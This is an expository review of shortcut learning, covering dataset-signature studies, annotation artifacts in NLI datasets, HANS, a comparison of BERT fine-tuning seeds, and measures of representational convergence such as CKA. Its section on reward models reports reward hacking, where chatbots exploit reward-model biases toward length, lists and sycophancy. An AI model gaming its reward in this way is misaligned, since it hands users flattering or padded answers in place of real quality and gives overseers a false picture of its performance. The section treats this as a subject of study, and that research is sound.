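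In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the signature by removing most of the information from the pictures and training a new network on what was left. Their network scored 82.0% on the original pictures.

| What remained of each picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, shuffled | almost 82% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
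| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse patterns only | 70.4% |
| A one-sentence caption written by an AI model | 63.8% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

This is unusually direct evidence of redundancy, because a picture's outlines and its average colour each partly predict the label, though neither contains the other. They are different aspects of the picture rather than separate regions, so they correspond to the "cues for one label" kind of redundancy. As with the BagNets, no single cue necessarily meets a strict tolerance.

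Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the signature is mostly a by-product of picture size. The collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 pixels leaves faint traces. They gave trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures with no objects in them, each 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp. Networks with three architectures assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. In another experiment, networks trained only on the errors introduced by resizing reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly more than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

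Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures without labels, to measure differences in content. They grouped the pictures by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the collections. The match was only 47%, so they concluded that the collections differ little in content.

That conclusion goes too far, because grouping by similarity finds the largest differences among pictures, perhaps between people and landscapes, and can miss a smaller difference between sources. Captions are also very unlikely to preserve traces of resizing, yet captions alone gave 63.8% accuracy. The collections probably differ moderately in content, and resizing traces add a strong extra clue.

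Networks can encode the signature without being trained on this task. Liu and He took a model that had learned from ImageNet without labels and had seen none of the three collections. Without changing the model, they trained a linear classifier on its internal features, and the classifier named the source correctly 76.2% of the time. A network that encodes the source may use it if it helps to predict the label, as it did in the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that modern networks also name the source of chest X-rays accurately, mainly from brightness and texture rather than anatomy.

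### Do networks make the same mistakes?

If networks share shortcuts, they should often fail on the same pictures. But two networks that are usually right will agree most of the time anyway. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore introduced error consistency, which measures how far two decision makers agree beyond what their accuracies predict. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

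Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose two networks each classify 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Now suppose that eight of each network's ten errors are on the same pictures. Both are then right on 88 pictures and wrong on 8, so the observed agreement is 0.96 and

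κ = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78.

In the 2020 experiments, convolutional networks with different architectures were highly consistent with one another, but their consistency with people was little better than chance. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a follow-up, tested more robust models. According to Burgert and colleagues, even those made different errors from people. Also in 2020, Guy Hacohen and colleagues reported that networks tend to learn the examples in a dataset in a similar order, even across architectures.

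Later work gives some support for shared errors, though on a coarser scale. The three architectures that Saleknia and Sabokrou trained to name datasets confused them in very similar ways. All did best on YFCC and worst on DataComp, and most of the pictures they misclassified were of sizes common to several collections. Brendel and Bethge had also found that BagNets and ordinary networks did well and badly on mostly the same classes. These comparisons are weaker evidence of shared errors than a high kappa would be, because two networks can do badly on the same class without misclassifying the same pictures.

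Even a high kappa does not identify a shortcut. Blurred pictures would raise it because they are hard for every network. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each network gives. If one network labels a cow on a beach a camel and another labels it a boat, kappa counts this as agreement. A stronger sign of a shared shortcut is that networks give the same wrong answer when researchers add a particular cue, as in the watermark test.

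### A verdict on each artifact

| Artifact | Is it redundantly encoded? | Do different networks learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Texture and other local detail | Yes, across the picture, but often in pieces too weak to identify the object alone | Yes, though how much they rely on it varies with training and subject matter, and the role of texture itself is in dispute |
| Background | The type of background usually is; the label is only partly recoverable from it | Yes, but more accurate networks tend to be misled less |
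| Carton watermark | Across examples, but hardly at all within a picture | Yes, strongly in many ImageNet models and perhaps only slightly in some CLIP models |
| Dataset signature | Yes, across many aspects of a picture | Yes, and a model can encode it without training on the task; whether it uses it depends on the label |

A theory based on redundancy within the input has trouble explaining the watermark, which occupies only one place in each picture. Different networks learn the watermark because it recurs in the training data and is easy to detect.

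## Annotation shortcuts: what text models share

Like the carton watermark, some cues in text datasets take up little of each example but appear in many. The best-studied ones come from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral).

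The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 550,000 such pairs. Its makers used captions of photographs as premises and paid online workers to write one hypothesis for each label. One caption describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses make these claims:

- Entailment: the loading dock has "at least three people" on it.
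- Neutral: the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family".
- Contradiction: she is "not taking money" for the sticks.

The label should depend on both sentences, but someone who had read many of these hypotheses could often guess it without reading the caption. "Not" suggests contradiction, a stated purpose suggests neutral, and a vague count such as "at least three" suggests entailment.

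### Models that never see the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it chose the correct label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

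In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test with a recurrent network, which reads the words in order. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. Two very different models therefore scored about the same, which suggests that they learned many of the same clues.

A test like this is called a partial-input baseline, because the model sees only part of the input it should need. Poliak and colleagues applied it to ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people had written the hypotheses. In another dataset, a program made the hypotheses by swapping words, and the swaps that changed the meaning often broke the grammar. In small samples of the hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, 88% of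 the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

A high score can reflect knowledge about the world rather than an artifact. In one dataset, the network correctly predicted, without access to the premise, that a sentence calling experts sentient was true and one calling a campaign sentient was false.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that see both sentences rely on the clues. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it had not. Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on SNLI's easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. A model that used only the same clues would have failed on nearly all the hard examples, so these models must also have used the premise. Some hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, in which case the gap overstates how much the models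 relied on the clues. Researchers still use hypothesis-only classifiers as baselines, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one from a pretrained language model.

### Many weak clues

The clues probably come from shortcuts workers took to write quickly. An easy way to contradict a caption about an activity is to write that the person is asleep. In the SNLI sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

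The instructions also contributed. They gave the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence, and "outdoors" and "animal" ended up among the five words most strongly associated with entailment. Workers who never met may have picked up the same habit from these instructions, much as photographers working separately all photographed cows on pasture.

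Hypothesis length is another clue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

The label is redundant here in the same weak sense as with BagNet's patches. With three equally common labels, an observer starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Learning that a hypothesis has at least 12 words can leave as much as 1.5 bits of that uncertainty. A classifier that uses all the words and is right 67% of the time still leaves about 1.25 bits, if its errors are evenly divided between the other two labels. No single clue comes close to meeting a strict tolerance, but several can occur in one sentence. The neutral sentence about the bamboo seller states a purpose and is also 12 words long, so deleting the purpose would remove both clues. In the contradiction, almost all the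 evidence for the label comes from the word "not".

The clues are harder to remove across the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues considered discarding the easy examples, but this can create new artifacts. If engineers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will occur mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, and a model can learn that pattern instead.

### Is every single-word clue spurious?

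In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can change what any word contributes. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader also understands it in a negated or sarcastic sentence. If "amazing" alone predicts the label in a dataset, a model can do well by learning how often the word appears with each label, without learning how words combine. They therefore define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that p(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

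They use a simple model to show how human habits break this rule. Suppose that a word would occur equally often with both labels, but that annotators reject a fraction r of the examples that pair it with the second label. For every example kept with the first label, 1 − r remain with the second, so

p(first label | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

If annotators reject half of those examples, the word indicates the first label 67% of the time. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and only makes it easier to detect. Suppose a word in SNLI occurs with one label 38% of the time instead of 33.3%. With 100 occurrences, the difference is about one standard error, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it is about ten standard errors.

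By this test, Gardner and colleagues found far more artifacts in SNLI than earlier work had, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to". They also gave a trained model single words as input. The model gave a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with it than for the least associated words. One-word inputs are unnatural, so this may not show how the model treats the words in full sentences.

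Hiring more annotators helps only if their habits differ. Individual quirks tend to cancel out, but habits that come from shared instructions or common usage do not.

Eisenstein, one of several researchers who have objected to the claim, replies that the condition is almost impossible to meet. Even in a tiny artificial language, several frequencies must balance exactly for every word to be uninformative. He also points out that it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. A word's frequency varies between sources much more than its meaning does. A correlation with "pizza" is therefore riskier than one with "amazing", although the condition treats them alike.

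Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words does not remove every spurious correlation. Suppose the training data consist of "very good" and "not bad", both labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", both labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some of these correlations are useful defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader needs to assume this when a text doesn't give the recipient's reaction.

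Much of this dispute is about the environment in which a model must work. Gardner and colleagues effectively require a model to handle any well-formed text, and "amazing" is unreliable in that setting. They agree that a system that only has to sort ordinary film reviews can sensibly use the word as a cue.

### One shortcut in four architectures

Some clues lie in the relation between premise and hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. They built a diagnostic set called HANS, in which the rule is wrong half the time. For example, "The doctor visited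 the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".

They trained four models on MultiNLI. One ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, one used a grammatical tree, and the fourth was BERT, a pretrained language model. All four were nearly perfect on HANS when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. People recruited online scored 75% and 77% on the two kinds of example, so they were not using the rule.

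The training data were a large part of the cause. When the researchers added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, three of the models did very well. The exception was the model that ignored word order, which could not tell some of the sentences apart.

However, HANS probably exaggerates the problem. Joshi and colleagues tested a newer model, RoBERTa-large, on examples with high overlap but no entailment. It scored 56.2% on those from HANS but 93.6% on those from MultiNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in the training data, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar grammar.

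### One hundred runs of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested whether repeated runs of a single architecture are almost identical, as one might expect if four architectures learn the same shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT (trained the pretrained model further) on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier.

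The runs were very similar on ordinary test data. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average, which implies an error consistency (kappa) of at least 0.74. All 100 runs were wrong on the same 526 of 9,815 examples. On the HANS examples where the first sentence does not entail the second, the results depended on the type of sentence.

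| Example | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" / "The athletes saw the author" | 0% | 3% | 0% |

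The first two rows are evidence against the simple claim that networks converge on the same shortcuts. These runs used the same data, architecture and pretrained weights but learned different rules. As with the cows on grass, ordinary test data could not have revealed the difference. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that different seeds almost always lead to the same shortcut, but only if counterexamples become vanishingly rare. In MultiNLI, about 11% of the relevant examples contradict the overlap rule, which may be enough to allow both outcomes.

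However, all 100 runs made nearly the same mistake on the passive sentences in the third row. Even on the types of overlap that varied most, the average run did worse than chance, so the runs shared a tendency that varied in strength. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the runs fall into two groups, one that uses grammar and one that mostly ignores word order. The groups occupy separate "basins", regions of low training error separated by weight settings with higher error. Chance apparently decides which of two common solutions a run reaches.

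A researcher who kept only what all 100 runs shared would therefore discard the shortcut for some sentences but keep it for passives.

### How annotators' habits reach reward models

Developers of chatbots collect a different kind of annotation. They show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. A reward model is a model trained on these choices to give each response a score that predicts people's preferences. The usual formula turns the scores r of responses A and B into a probability:

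P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of 1 point means people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, or have it write several and keep the best-scoring one. Researchers call it reward hacking when the chatbot scores well by exploiting errors in the reward model.

Preference data contains people's choices but not their reasons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that the responses people choose tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn length as a substitute for quality. Training a chatbot against that reward model can then turn a slight preference for length into a strong one.

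One common safeguard is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds. They pretrained a language model five times, using a different seed and therefore a different sample of text each time, then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data. A fine-tuning ensemble contains five reward models from the same pretrained copy, and a pretraining ensemble contains one from each copy.

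The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but often gave different responses the highest score. When two of the largest models scored the same 64 summaries, their top-scoring summary matched 43% of the time if they started from the same pretrained copy and 26% if they did not. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time.

The table shows how often the response that each method chose beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model.

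| Method | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The more the members differed, the more the ensemble helped. But the judge had learned from the same preference data, so it could share the members' errors. When the researchers trained language models against the ensembles, a separate language model that had not seen those data detected more reward hacking.

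Even the members of pretraining ensembles shared errors. Training against such an ensemble doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text they copied from the source, although people's preferred summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The assistant trained against an ensemble began to write lists in about half of its replies, and so did the assistants trained on three of the five individual members. This error is harder to blame on annotators, because lists made up roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that once training pushes responses far from anything in the preference data, all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

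Averaging cannot remove an error that every member of an ensemble shares. Suppose each member's score is the true value plus a shared error b and an independent error of typical size s. The average of five members still contains all of b, while the independent part shrinks to s/√5, or about 0.45s. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as the ensemble grows, a language model trained on its scores approaches what the biased average rewards.

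### The same habits in newer models

Reward models have improved since then, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found several of these biases in five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The five models come from only three developers, and three of the models share a training method, so this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

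Length no longer affects all the models in the same way. The researchers had a language model lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest reward model scored the long versions higher, but several newer ones scored them lower and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for longer answers and apparently overcorrected. The length bias was well known, which may explain why it changed while the bias against uncertainty remained.

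Removing a bias can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Length, like the word "not", can be necessary without being sufficient. Some of the pressure towards length comes from scoring rules rather than people's choices. The same paper describes responses growing longer when developers scored them against a checklist, because 90.2% of the checklist's weight rewarded including something.

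Language models used as judges have similar biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five that affect both reward models and model judges, including preferences for length, lists and flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies another five, all stylistic, such as bias related to the number of paragraphs.

Written instructions do not necessarily prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared responses under a set of principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, using a list of named qualities to see how much each one counted. Sycophancy still raised the score, but because it was a separate item, the researchers could penalise it directly. The trained models' ratings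 of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

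## Convergence: how researchers measure whether networks learned the same thing

Most comparisons so far concerned a cue that researchers already suspected, such as a watermark or the word "not". Claims that networks are converging usually rest on a broader comparison of their internal representations, which doesn't require researchers to name a feature in advance. This lets them compare very different networks, but a high similarity score does not identify what the networks share.

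### Two measures on five pictures

To compare two networks, researchers look at which inputs each one represents similarly. Each network represents a picture as a list of numbers, but researchers can't compare the two lists entry by entry, because they may differ in length and the third number in one has no particular relation to the third number in the other.

Suppose three pictures show cows on grass and two show camels on sand. For each picture, Network A computes one number that measures how cow-like the animal's outline is, and Network B computes one that measures how green the ground is.

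| | Cow 1 | Cow 2 | Cow 3 | Camel 1 | Camel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A (outline) | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Network B (ground) | 9 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of close neighbours that two networks have in common. For each picture, the researcher lists the k closest other pictures in each network and counts how many are on both lists, ignoring the exact distances. Here k is 1. Network A places cow 1 closest to cow 2, while B places it closest to cow 3. Cow 2's nearest neighbour also differs between the networks, but the other three pictures each have the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6.

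Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes account of how similar every pair of pictures is. The researcher first subtracts each network's average from its numbers. For each pair of pictures i and j, the researcher then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The resulting table of similarities, K(i, j), is the network's kernel. CKA measures how closely the two kernels match, apart from their overall scale:

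CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²).

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. If each network computes only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two numbers. In this example, CKA is 48² / (60 × 46) ≈ 0.83.

A network that detects only outlines and a network that detects only ground have a CKA of 0.83 because outline and ground vary together in these pictures. If a researcher swaps the ground under cow 3 and camel 2, network B's numbers for those two pictures become 2 and 7, CKA falls to 0.12, and the neighbour overlap falls to 0, even though neither network has changed. Outline and ground were confounded in the original pictures, and no similarity score computed from such pictures can distinguish the two features.

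### The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap for their main measurements. They grouped 78 vision models by how well they did on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then compared how the models represented photographs of places. The models that did well had closely similar representations, while those of the weak models varied more.

The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave each picture to the vision model and its caption to the language model, then checked whether the two had the same neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours that matched those of the vision models more closely. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

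The overlap between language and vision networks reached only 0.16, meaning that about five in six neighbours differed. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 picture–caption pairs, so the agreement is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. Part of the gap comes from details that captions omit, since more detailed captions produced higher scores.

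Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best available representation. Finally, they expect simplicity bias to be stronger in larger networks, and to lead those networks to the same simple fit when many others are possible.

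Simplicity bias can also make networks converge on a shortcut, as with the digits and vehicles. Training on many tasks offers more protection against some shortcuts. A watermark that identifies cartons is useless for most other tasks, so broad training makes a network less likely to rely on it. But grass helps identify the animal, the place and perhaps the season, so broad training makes a network more likely to represent it.

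### What the networks would converge to

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each kind of sensor records every event in its own way without losing information. A network learns to judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best representation makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

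PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. No sensor loses information, so pictures and text yield the same PMI values and the same ideal representation. In a small test on real data, the researchers arranged colours by how often they occurred together in photographs and, separately, by their use in text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

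The same argument works for distance in space. If patches of cow appear next to patches of grass three times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 3 ≈ 1.1, and every ideal learner must represent cow and grass as similar. This accurately models the photographs, but the derivation does not distinguish pairings that hold everywhere from pairings that depend on where the photographers went. Huh and colleagues accept a similar point about social bias, and expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately.

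*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the assumption that sensors are lossless, which Huh and colleagues had listed as a limitation. A caption that reads "a cow", for example, omits the ground under the cow. The paper also argues that the proposed endpoint, a statistical model of reality, is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

### How chance raises the scores

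*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identified two reasons why larger networks can seem more alike than they are. One is width, the number d of values in each representation. If two unrelated networks process n inputs, their expected CKA is of order d/n, because having more values and fewer inputs allows more accidental matches. In the comparisons of language and vision models, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

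Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA when the inputs are paired at random:

chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1).

P is a network's effective number of dimensions. It is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.10 by chance, and two with 500 each would score about 0.49. The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of the networks' width.

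The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Shuffling the captions corrects for both effects. It pairs each picture with the wrong caption, so any remaining similarity is accidental. The researchers repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

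(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

When researchers report the best pair of layers, they also search for the best pair after every shuffle, so that τ accounts for the higher score that comes from choosing the best of many pairs.

The correction largely removed the trend in CKA, whose correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Networks agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but networks can have the same neighbours without having the same overall geometry.

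Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain shared neighbourhoods by proposing that each object has a few attributes, which networks agree on but weight differently. Two objects with many attributes in common will then be neighbours in every good network, even if the exact distances vary. The researchers also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, presumably because scarce data make representations noisier. Under their proposal, "stands on grass" could be an attribute just like "has horns", and its frequency in photographs would help networks agree on it.

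### The dispute over distances and corrections

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap mixes two questions, because CKA both covers the whole collection and depends on exact similarities. The paper therefore tests a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two trees share. After the shuffling correction, this overlap still rose with model ability. The trend weakened when the lengths of shared links also had to match, and a similar requirement weakened the trend for shared neighbours. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

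Shi and colleagues reply that the tree measure is less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but this overlap did not clearly increase with model size.

They also question whether the correction for CKA is fair. The table shows the rank correlation between language model size and CKA with vision models, using the best pair of layers. A value of 1 means that a larger language model always had a higher CKA than a smaller one.

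| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

If the best score rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.50 for a large one while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the corrected score falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score. That may not be the pair with the best real match, so the correction can lower the score of a good match in one layer because a different layer is wide. When they fixed the layers in advance, using either the middle or the last ones, the corrected trend did not change direction in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

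Their own results complicate this diagnosis. Correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best pair should have avoided the problem, but it also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, contrary to their prediction. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each rest on only three model sizes.

Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values in the representations before comparing them. More worryingly, when Shi and colleagues left out this step, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Neighbour overlap had survived the earlier corrections, so this is a reason for caution about the Aristotelian claim too.

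The measured overlap also depends on the number of test pictures. With ten neighbours, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 pictures to 0.0085 on 16,384. The chance level fell by a larger factor, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from roughly 2 times chance to 14 times chance. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, interpreted a similar fall as evidence that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the stricter test. In a larger collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are more similar to it, so matching them requires finer agreement.

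### Easy features take up more of the representation

Even a perfectly corrected score does not weight features by their importance to the network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new examples, so both features were equally important to the task.

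The easy feature nevertheless accounted for much more of the variation in the layer just before the output. When the researchers plotted the two directions with the most variation, the examples formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature, and the hard one was practically invisible. But a small change along the hard feature's direction flipped the networks' predictions of that feature without changing their predictions of the easy one, which showed that the networks were using the hard feature.

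Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so part of it came from the order of learning. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less of the representation than equally difficult ones present in half of them. But networks did not always favour easy features. In one experiment with pictures, simple convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though colour was still the easiest feature for them to learn.

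CKA effectively squares the variance of each feature, so a feature with nine times the variance of another counts 81 times as much. Suppose a network represents two independent features, and the easy one has nine times the variance of the hard one. A second network that represents only the easy feature has a CKA of 81 / (9 × √82) ≈ 0.99 with the first. A third network that represents only the hard feature has a CKA of 1/√82 ≈ 0.11 with the first.

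If the easy feature is the grass and the hard one is the animal's outline, a network that has never learned the outline can seem almost identical to one that has. Even when two networks use the outline in the same way, nearly all of their similarity may come from the grass.

### Language models that agree when they are wrong

If networks become more alike because they model the world correctly, they should be most alike on problems they can solve. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models and 800 problems about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic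 allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they did not test this explanation.

Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their architectures and the inputs.

The CKA values are hard to interpret because each group contained only about 200 problems and the researchers did not correct for width. But neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of about 0.02 for groups of this size, showed differences in the same direction. It was higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), and higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). The direction of both results is therefore more credible than the exact CKA scores.

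The evidence that the models reason differently is weaker. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models process the question similarly and then reason differently. But the late layers also prepare the output in each model's own vocabulary, which could lower CKA even if the reasoning were the same.

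A classifier trained on one model could predict with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The classifiers had therefore found little shared information, and removing the information they used changed only 1.5% of the models' answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one.

### Features that networks share with brains

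The strongest evidence that shared features are more than by-products of training comes from comparing networks with brains, which did not learn from ImageNet. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) split the representations of many vision networks into more than 200,000 dimensions. They scored how well other networks, and separately brain activity, could predict each dimension. The brain data came from eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs in a scanner.

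Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain, but those that networks shared could usually be predicted from brain activity too. The rank correlation between how widely networks shared a dimension and how well brain activity predicted it was 0.61 for networks that differed only in their random seeds, 0.65 for networks with different architectures and 0.68 for networks trained on different tasks. Dimensions with more variance might be easier to predict from anything, so Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank by variance. The correlations were then lower but still clear, at 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32.

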